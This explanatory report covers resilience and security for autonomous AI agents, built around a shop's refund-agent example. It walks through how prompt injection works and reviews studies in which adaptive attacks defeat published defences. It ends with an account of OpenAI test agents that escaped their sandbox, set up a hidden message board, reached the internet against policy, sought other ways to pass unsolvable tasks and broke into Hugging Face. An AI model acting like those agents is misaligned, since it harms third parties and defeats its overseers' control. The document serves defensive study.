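# Anticipation, adaptation and recovery alongside preventive security for autonomous AI systems

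## What do prevention, anticipation, adaptation and recovery mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent uses a language model to plan and to act through tools such as browsers, code, email or databases. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, whereas an agent sends the message, changes the record or moves the money itself. The familiar way to protect an agent is with preventive controls, which are meant to stop harmful events before they happen. They include filters, permission limits and sandboxes (closed environments in which code can run without affecting anything else). Resilience is the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and failures while keeping essential functions going.

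Official bodies now ask organisations to prepare for incidents as well as try to prevent them. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), telling organisations to anticipate what could go wrong with their agents and to monitor them. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) assumes that incidents are inevitable and concludes that organisations need stronger detective controls, which limit the damage once an incident occurs, as well as preventive ones.

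### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent reads incoming email, queries a customer database and issues refunds. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken. The agent finds the order, checks the complaint against the shop's refund policy, refunds £40 to the customer's card, sends a reply and stores a note about the case.

The model takes in text and outputs the next step as text. Software around the model assembles its input from the shop's instructions, the email and any database results, then carries out the step the model chose. The tools are the functions this software can call, the memory holds notes that persist between cases, and the credentials are the keys that give the agent access to the mail server, the database and the payment service. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices* gives a similar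 list in its summary of the six-agency guidance. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) also includes the people who supervise the agent and the environment it acts on. In the shop, a supervisor approves large refunds, and the environment includes the customers and their banks.

Each part can carry its own preventive control:

| Part | Role in the refund agent | Example of a preventive control |
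|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets the complaint and selects the next step | Training to ignore instructions that arrive inside emails |
| Surrounding software | Builds the model's input and executes its choices | A filter on incoming mail; a fixed rule that holds any refund above £100 for the supervisor |
| Tools | Mailbox, database query, refund function | A refund function that pays only to the card used for the order |
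| Memory | Notes on past cases | A check on customers' text before it enters the notes |
| Credentials | Keys to the mail server, database and payment service | A database key that permits reading but no changes |

Now a real customer sends a malicious email. It opens with an ordinary complaint about a late parcel, but a later paragraph, posing as a notice from the shop's management, tells the assistant to refund the sender's last ten orders, at £90 each, and to include other recent customers' addresses in its reply. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It can work because the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as text in the same input, with nothing that reliably marks which text is an instruction and which is correspondence.

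If the filter and the model's training both miss the paragraph, the other controls in the table offer little help, because each refund is under £100, the money goes back to the card that paid, and the database key allows the agent to read addresses. Computer scientists call this pattern the confused deputy, in which someone gets a program to use its legitimate powers on their behalf when they don't have those powers themselves. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, point out that an agent with broad privileges becomes both the means of access and the access control.

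How much harm a compromised or failing agent can do depends on its blast radius, which is everything it can affect with the access it holds. Dark Reading's *NIST Cyber-Resiliency Framework Extended to Include Critical Infrastructure Controls* uses the term for the potential damage that resilient design limits. The refund agent's blast radius includes the mailbox, every customer record that the database key opens, and whatever sum the payment service will release.

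### Four goals and one malicious email

*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), a publication of the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also known as SP 800-160 Volume 2, names four resilience goals for computer systems in general: anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. It focuses on the "advanced persistent threat", a skilled and well-funded intruder who gets in, stays hidden for months and adjusts to the defence. It assumes that such an intruder will sometimes breach any system, however well designed. A refund fraudster has much less skill and money, but the assumption arguably suits the shop at least as well, because anyone with an email account can put text in front of the agent, and the agent's job is to read strangers' text.

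Ross and colleagues define anticipating as to "maintain a state of informed preparedness for adversity". Before the email arrives, the shop's staff work out what a hostile message could make the agent do, then write a response plan and rehearse it. They decide who may switch the agent off at night and make sure the logs link each refund to the email that led to it. Ross and colleagues also list deterrence, avoidance and prevention among the strategies for this goal, so the mail filter is part of anticipation too.

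To withstand is to continue essential functions despite the adversity. The shop must first know which functions are essential, and these are probably fewer than the agent performs. Customers with broken goods need their money back, for example, but not within a minute. In the NIST text, this goal does not depend on detection, which matters a good deal for agents. Suppose fraudsters share the trick and the agent pays out one £90 refund every two seconds. An hour of unnoticed abuse then costs £162,000. A ceiling of £2,000 an hour on total refunds across all customers would limit that loss to £2,000, even if nobody noticed the attack. The ceiling will also delay some honest refunds, which the shop accepts. If staff do notice the attack, they can stop using the agent for a day and answer the mail by hand.

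Recovery means restoring functions during and after the event. Ross and colleagues distinguish reversion to an earlier state known to be acceptable, reconstitution of critical functions from whatever resources remain, and replacement of suspect components. Staff at the shop would issue new credentials, correct the order records and clear the agent's memory of anything the email planted there. Ross and colleagues see the hard part as judging how far to trust what has been restored. If last night's backup of the memory already contains a planted note that "management has approved bulk refunds", restoring the backup also restores the note. Nor can a backup retrieve addresses that have already been sent outside the shop.

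The fourth goal, adapt, is to modify functions or their supporting capabilities as the technical, operational or threat environment changes. NIST describes this in terms of predicted changes, but its strategies include correction, which means adding or removing controls to address an identified weakness. The shop could, for example, add a rule that no single email can trigger more than one refund. Blocking only the exact wording of the malicious paragraph would do little against an adaptive attack, which is designed or optimised against the particular defence it faces.

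The goals can overlap. Recovery can begin while the attack is still running, and Ross and colleagues warn that an intruder may exploit the confusion of recovery to gain a new foothold.

### Security, robustness, fault tolerance and resilience

Several related terms describe a system that holds up when something goes wrong, and the refund case shows how they differ. Fault tolerance is the built-in capability to keep executing a function correctly when hardware or software develops a fault. If the payment service times out, a fault-tolerant refund agent retries without paying twice. Fault tolerance doesn't protect against the malicious email, because no component has broken. A spare copy of the agent would read the same email and could well make the same ten refunds.

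Machine learning researchers commonly call a model robust if it keeps choosing the right action when its inputs vary, including when an attacker chooses the wording. The model in the refund agent would be robust to the false notice if it ignored every phrasing of it, and the shop would then have less need of other defences. Resilience concerns what happens when the model fails to ignore the notice.

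Security is the hardest of the four terms to define. Ross and colleagues give two definitions. The first is freedom from conditions that can cause loss of assets with unacceptable consequences. The second covers protective measures of every kind, including detection and recovery, so it overlaps heavily with resilience. They observe that many practitioners use a narrower meaning, which is keeping information confidential, unaltered and available. Security and resilience can also conflict, because a system may have to pass through an insecure state for a while to keep an essential function running, as when the shop's staff take over refunds by hand and skip some of the usual checks.

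Li and Zhu use the narrower sense in their December 2025 chapter, where security aims to prevent and detect intrusions, and resilience complements it by providing continuity and recovery after a breach. They argue that connected systems now have too many points of entry for anyone to protect them all, that technical defences offer limited help against attackers who exploit human trust, and that automated attacks move at machine speed. Some breaches will therefore succeed, and a defender who has only prevention will have no way to keep operating or recover. Because money and attention are limited, putting more into either security or resilience leaves less for the other.

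Most of the chapter is about agents that defend networks rather than about defending agents, and its argument is conceptual, with no measurement of how often breaches occur. The point about complementarity holds despite both limits. It doesn't depend on the chapter's strong premise that breaches are inevitable, because a modest chance of a serious breach is enough to justify some preparation. The broader call for a shift away from "prevention-centric" security requires more support, because it depends on how well recovery works and how much harm it can reverse.

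Jenkins and colleagues instead treat prevention as part of resilience. In their horizon-scanning paper of July 2026, they define a resilient agentic system as one that integrates prevention, preparation, detection, recovery and adaptation. The definition came out of a workshop in Valencia on 11–13 March 2026, where 30 experts from universities, industry and government worked in three fixed groups. On the first day they imagined future uses of agents and the security and privacy problems these would bring. They examined what makes those problems hard on the second day and proposed research and policy on the third. Facilitators merged the groups' notes after each session, and the team used a language model to help summarise and cluster them. Because the findings are organised expert judgement, they are good evidence of what specialists worry about, but not of how often agents fail or which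 defences work.

The workshop's definition also includes people in the resilient system. Developers, operators and regulators help to detect failures and decide what counts as safe, and Jenkins and colleagues expect agents to drift from their purpose if organisations remove those people for efficiency. They also warn that an agent may create a new weakness when it adapts its behaviour after a mistake.

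NIST's treatment of prevention is closer to the workshop's than to Li and Zhu's. Ross and colleagues list prevention as a way to anticipate and also make "prevent or avoid" one of their objectives, though they consider it feasible only under restricted circumstances. The three accounts differ little in substance, since all of them recommend both the filter and the recovery plan. But if prevention counts towards resilience, a shop that buys a better filter can report that it has become more resilient while it still has no way to withdraw the agent's keys. Naming preventive controls separately makes that gap visible.

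### Attack, overreach and error

The malicious email is only one way the shop could end up paying ten wrong refunds. The agent could also exceed its instructions without any outsider prompting it. Suppose its task is to clear the complaints queue, but the supervisor is slow to approve refunds. The agent might find an administrator's key in a configuration file and use it to approve the refunds itself. The cause could also be a mistake, such as the agent confusing two customers with the same name or a programmer misplacing a decimal point.

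United States agencies have begun to distinguish attack from overreach in their guidance. In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies published practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the action. The malicious email therefore falls outside the definition, because an attacker directed the agent, while the borrowed administrator's key could fall within it. Unlike the usual cybersecurity incident, in which the computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system.

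Ordinary errors need to be treated separately from security failures. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, an account of a NIST workshop report, notes that a technically secure system can still do harm through a wrong output or an unsafe decision. NIST is considering splitting its general incident-response guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

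The shop must first stop the refunds and correct its records, whatever the cause. The cause matters for adaptation, because a better mail filter would do nothing about the administrator's key or the decimal point. The cause may be hard to establish, because staff see the ten refunds before they know the reason, and Ross and colleagues caution that a skilled intruder can make an attack look like human error. Causes can also combine, as when an injected instruction starts the trouble and the agent then goes further than the attacker asked.

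### Why an agent is harder to contain than other software

Ordinary software also has bugs and attackers, but an agent differs from it first in its untrusted input. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a summary of the six-agency document, lists prompt injection among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models, and notes that each external data source or tool opens another route for it. The shop cannot close the main route without shutting down its customer service.

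The agent then acts with valid credentials. When it requests a refund, the payment service receives a correct key and a permitted amount, so the request passes its checks. Investigating afterwards is also difficult because, as Jenkins and colleagues observe, the actions of people and agents are hard to tell apart in system logs.

An agent's speed leaves people less time to step in. According to MeriTalk, participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures and automated attacks may unfold faster than human responders can react. For example, a supervisor's evening check of the refund log is a sound safeguard against a dishonest clerk but a weak one against an agent that can process a day's refunds by noon.

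Behaviour also varies from run to run. The agent may refuse the malicious email one day and obey an almost identical one the next, so a passed test is weaker evidence than it would be for a conventional program. Jenkins and colleagues consider this variation a structural feature of agents that better testing will not remove, and they conclude that a single certification before launch is insufficient. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from the same workshop that investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident when the system gives different outputs under similar conditions.

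Finally, agents are connected to other systems and to one another. ExecutiveGov adds that isolating one machine may not stop the unauthorised activity, because an agent reaches several tools and connected services. Suppose a second agent at the shop reads the refund notes and orders replacement stock. If the notes contain ten false complaints about broken kettles, the second agent orders ten new kettles, and switching off the refund agent does not cancel the order.

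## Why do preventive controls fail against attackers who adapt?

The shop's mail filter and its model's training are both meant to stop messages like the false notice from management. Developers usually test such controls on a fixed collection of known malicious texts and report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. But a fraudster whose first email fails can change the wording and send another, so a low success rate on the fixed collection is a poor predictor of whether the revised emails will succeed.

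### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods tuned to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Three of the defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the untrusted material, for example with special delimiters, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage that an optimiser has tuned to block harmful requests. Another three (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks. Four more (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are filters that use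 a separate model to classify text as safe or unsafe.

The remaining two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign that the text has taken over the model. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, the incoming text probably caused them. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The other ten defences target prompt injection.

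Each attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close they came to the goal, and kept and revised the promising ones. Gradient-based attacks used the model's internal calculations to find wording changes that would push it towards the attacker's goal. Reinforcement learning trained an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. In the search attack, a language model rewrote a pool of candidates while a second model graded them, for up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth method was an online contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. The team chose the methods it expected to work on each defence.

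The table gives results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on AgentDojo. This benchmark simulates office tasks in which the material the agent reads contains hostile text. The stock attack is AgentDojo's fixed template. The search attack counts as successful in a scenario if any attempt achieved the attacker's goal.

| Defence | Scenarios broken by the stock attack | Scenarios broken by adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
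|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. The defences also did little to slow the search. When it succeeded, it took a median of 13 queries with no defence and between 14 and 46 with one. The defences outside the table did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning broke StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tested. Secrecy gave MELON some protection. On a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any knowledge of the defence, and in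 95% once the attacker had its full description.

The contestants collectively broke all 29 scenarios that they and the search both attempted, and the search broke 69% of them. But most individual submissions failed. With MELON protecting one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. Some attacks still worked, but each attempt was much less likely to succeed, which matters if a defender can notice and block repeated tries. In several other pairings of model and defence, the success rate was higher with the defence than without it.

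The test conditions favoured the attacker. The search received the agent's outputs and, when it attacked filters, the detector's confidence score, whereas a fraudster who emails the shop sees only a reply or a refund. Nasr and colleagues follow the security research convention of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. That seems fair for a product many companies use, since an attacker can obtain a copy and practise on it in private. The workshop paper *Locks Tested Without Burglars* suggests that such preparation now takes little skill. In its experiments, AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON, and wrote attacks tailored to them, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

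*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found the same weakness in agents. It tested eight defences: three detectors, four ways of altering the model's input, and one form of extra training. The tests used 100 cases and two agents built on small open models. Without any defence, the original attacks succeeded in 56% of cases against one agent and 9% against the other. Extra training cut the 56% rate to 12%. After Zhan and colleagues optimised the attacks against each defence, every success rate rose above 50%, even on the agent that had started at 9%. One detector that had flagged 61% of the original attacks caught 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

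These attacks required full access to the internals of both the agent and the defence, which nobody outside the developer has for a closed commercial model. Nasr and colleagues' search attack needs no such access, so closed models are less protected than this requirement suggests.

### Repeated attempts and stacked layers

Suppose each malicious email has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. An attacker who sends 500 emails then has about a 99.3% chance that at least one works. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Email is almost free to send, so a control that stops 99% of attempts may only delay a patient attacker.

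Repeated attacks are not independent of each other. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The reported rates are lower, probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others fall quickly, so later attempts are increasingly spent on the hard ones. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the risk, although a 63% success rate is still high.

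Defenders often respond by adding layers. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. But suppose half of each layer's misses share one cause, such as a message that reads exactly like ordinary office business. Then 5% of attacks get past all three layers because of that cause alone. The remaining misses rarely coincide, so the total stays at about 5%, fifty times the rate for independent layers.

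Even the 5% figure applies only if the attacker picks attacks at random. An adaptive attacker looks for the shared cause and keeps using it once they find it. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept working against several filters combined, though they still see filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Different models also appear to share weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, the attacker had to trigger a harmful action and hide it from the agent's final reply. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against each of the others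 between 44% and 81% of the time. The contest tested agents rather than filters, so it is only indirect evidence about layered defences, but it gives a shop whose filter and agent are both language models reason to doubt that they fail independently.

### Have newer models changed the picture?

Models have become much better at resisting known attacks. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026. According to TechFeed, in a benchmark developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) lists rates after 15 attempts of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports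 that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios.

The new benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an attack success rate on the older test of 0.1% after one attempt and near zero after 100. If the summary is accurate, those rates are far below the 63% for Opus 4.5.

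Such figures depend heavily on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own evaluations of GPT-5.6, indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, a sibling model. But on the Gray Swan benchmark, Luna did far worse than Sol, with an attack success rate of 43.9% after 15 attempts.

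Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat found in the documentation for Opus 4.6 that attacks in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%. Buyers can't always make such comparisons because developers report different amounts of detail. In VentureBeat's survey of developers' safety documents, Anthropic's for Opus 4.8 gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google's for Gemini 3 gave no injection results.

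Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts all failed. If those attempts were a fair sample of what an attacker would try, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%. They may not be, so Willison still advises against any deployment where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, described a better attacker made up of 16 AI agents that searched for injections together. The agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and a leaderboard of the best attempts, and could query the target up to 320 times in total. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to make the target carry out a specific action unrelated to the user's task. The table shows the results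 when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model.

| Target model | Scenarios broken within 150 queries | Scenarios broken within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks carried over from the Gray Swan contest had succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Gemini 4 Argon would also have looked secure if tested only against weaker attackers, since three older Gemini models used as attackers failed to break any scenario within 150 queries. A security result therefore depends partly on the attacker used in the test, and it goes out of date when a better attacker arrives.

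The swarm's success also grew faster than the formula for independent attempts predicts. If every query had the same chance of success, a rate of 13% after 150 queries would rise to about 26% after 320, but the swarm reached 34%. With only 100 scenarios, random variation could explain part of the gap, though we would expect such a gap from an attacker that learns.

Two features of the experiment make the models look weaker than the products built on them. The unwanted actions were mostly harmless, such as logging a set of health readings, and a model that follows a planted instruction to do this might still refuse to send money. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to test obedience to planted instructions separately from knowledge of what is dangerous. They also switched off the Gemini models' external defences. In a smaller test with those defences on, a variant of the attack succeeded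 in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries. The study did not include Claude or GPT models, so it does not show how Opus 5 would perform.

Current models have thus made the casual fraudster, who copies a known trick and tries it a few times, less likely to succeed. The evidence doesn't support the same confidence about an attacker with a strong model and a few hundred queries. Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low success rate adds up, because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside messages a day. In their contest, successful attacks on every model increased roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a new three-week bounty for attacks on agents as companies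 deploy them.

### Where the weakness comes from

Because instructions and correspondence share one input, developers train the model to distrust commands that look out of place. A capable attacker therefore writes text that looks like it belongs. Many of the successful attacks reported by Nasr and colleagues contained nothing obviously harmful and presented the unwanted action as a required step in the user's task. Kurakin and colleagues found that their strongest attacker was particularly good at this. Real office mail often contains such steps ("please log the change before you rebook"), so a filter strict enough to catch every false one will also block honest mail. This probably explains much of the drop in completed tasks when the Protect AI and PIGuard filters were used.

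Permissions don't prevent harm when the agent needs to be able to perform the harmful action as part of its job. In one contest scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, hostile text contains instructions for an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking messages as read is part of the assistant's job, and the user misses the deadline. Harm can also arise from a sequence of acceptable actions. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which are each routine administrative tasks but together amount to a ransomware attack.

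Controls also depend on people setting them up correctly. Suppose a programmer at the shop enters the £100 refund limit as 10,000 pence, but the payment service counts in pounds. The rule then lets through any refund below £10,000. Ordinary refunds won't reveal the mistake, but an attacker who tries steadily larger claims will find it. Sandboxes can fail as well, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Commercial pressure can also weaken a control that was set up correctly. Staff who find that a filter blocks half their legitimate mail will loosen its threshold, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters' modest resistance would survive such tuning.

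Finally, developers tend to test defences against old attacks. Public benchmarks contain attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers use similar examples to build their defences. Nasr and colleagues found that defences that stopped nearly all the attacks in public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. Researchers working on image classifiers had found the same problem years earlier. Training classifiers on a fixed set of manipulated images failed to protect them. Only generating new attacks throughout training gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack generated.

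OpenAI now does something similar with GPT-Red, a model trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeed only about 0.05% of the time, but the indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests, which are hidden in emails, web pages or files, succeed 3.77% of the time, as noted above. Developers can also retrain a filter after an attack, but the attacker can then adapt to the new version.

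### Separating untrusted data from control

Schneier thinks that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, even as developers get better at blocking it in specific cases. The best reply is to point to designs that don't depend on the model recognising an attack. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Several people who helped design it, including Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

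CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out instructions exactly as written. The planning model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program before the second model reads any untrusted material. The second model extracts values from that material but has no access to tools. The interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks each tool call against rules people wrote in advance.

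In the shop, the trusted request would be the standing instruction to handle complaints. The resulting program might read the email, extract an order number and the type of complaint, look up the order, apply the refund policy and send a reply. The malicious email reaches only the second model. It can cause that model to return a wrong order number or a false complaint, but it cannot add nine more refunds, because the program contains only one refund step. A rule that each customer's data may go only to that customer would stop the agent from sending other people's addresses, since the interpreter tracks which record each address came from.

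This guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the program, although it can influence which existing branches the program takes. It also guarantees that no tool call runs if the origin or destination of its data breaks a rule. Both guarantees hold however clever the attacker's text is, however many attempts or agents the attacker uses, and however badly the second model behaves, provided that the interpreter works correctly and every action passes through it.

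Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their experiments because attacks on those designs were certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Their results are therefore evidence against defences that rely on a model's judgement, but not against prevention in general.

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. This moderate loss, about one task in twelve, is much smaller than the loss the Protect AI and PIGuard filters caused in the other study, and CaMeL's protection is far stronger. However, AgentDojo's tasks may suit the approach unusually well. Nasr and colleagues caution that designs that fix the plan in advance apply to a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce an agent's usefulness. A request such as "do whatever my accountant's email asks" is a problem for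 any of these designs, because the untrusted message is supposed to determine the plan.

Much of the shop's risk also lies outside the guarantees. A customer can still claim that an undamaged kettle arrived broken and collect £40, because the program accepts the customer's account as data. Hostile text can distort a summary that a supervisor relies on without triggering any forbidden action. The planning model may misinterpret an honest request and write the wrong program, and the interpreter will run it if it breaks no rule. People write the rules, and they can leave one out or make one too strict. If overly strict rules mean the interpreter sends the supervisor dozens of harmless exceptions to approve each day, the supervisor may start approving them without reading.

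## What did the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 show?

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the production systems that run Hugging Face's public service, although nobody had told them to. This would probably count as a control incident for OpenAI under the federal definition of October 2026, because its own agents had overstepped, while Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion by an unknown attacker. Both companies published detailed accounts, so we can follow the failures and the recovery from each side.

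### Warnings at OpenAI, May to July

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, often without internet access. It gave them access to an internal package store, Artifactory, so that they could install software. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble to training tasks that agents could not complete as intended. On 8 May, one agent needed online files that it had no permitted way to open. It tried to reach the internet through the store and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file wrote a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the store served as a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden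 internet access.

A second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning on the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They saw that agents were using the store as a message board and a way into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store and it went down. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with the known weakness blocked, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

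The isolation of the agents had failed, but detection worked three times in about six weeks. OpenAI lacked a reliable way to turn sightings into decisions. It says that staff saw the message board in late May and again on 27 June, but that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or its significance. In a shorter account from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

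The recovery of 5–6 July was quick, but it covered only the server. OpenAI had trained one of its research models during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet, and rebuilding the store did not change what that model had learned. Agents running on the model built a new board on 8 July. OpenAI's technical report dates the rebuild to 01:16 UTC on 6 July, while the timeline in its shorter account lists it under 8 July. The earlier date fits better with the restart of evaluations on 7 July.

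### The test environment fails

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents again reached the public internet. Over the next two days, agents left their test environment by exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities in the software around it.

OpenAI wanted these tests to measure the most the models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests in its products and used versions of the models that refused less often. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which drove most of the intrusion, was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

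The tasks made matters worse because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they kept looking for other ways to pass. The longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join the board.

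The network limits, the sandbox and the separation between agents shared a weak point, because all the agents could reach the same package store. The defence therefore had fewer independent layers than it appeared to. Stacked filters have the same problem. OpenAI now recommends controls that work independently of one another.

OpenAI also had a detective control that might have helped. It uses monitoring models to check its agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques after studying this incident, so detecting it now is weaker evidence that they would detect an unfamiliar attack. An alert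 would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

### Inside Hugging Face, 11–13 July

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The agents then entered Hugging Face through the service that processes user-uploaded datasets. That service first leaked internal credentials at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The agents ran their first commands there at 16:07, and in under 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

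Preventive controls failed in two ways. The dataset service accepted hostile files, and the credentials it could reach gave access to too many systems. The agents used them to get into cloud accounts, the internal network, the staff messaging platform and the source code, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Some permission limits worked. Hugging Face's systems blocked one GPT-5.6 Sol agent from reading more widely in a cluster. Agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never reached released software.

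The published dates and counts look inconsistent mainly because they measure different things. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which runs from 9 to 13 July because it includes preparation on a third party's computer. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face itself to 11–13 July. Both fit *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), which describes a campaign of four and a half days, with about two and a half spent inside Hugging Face.

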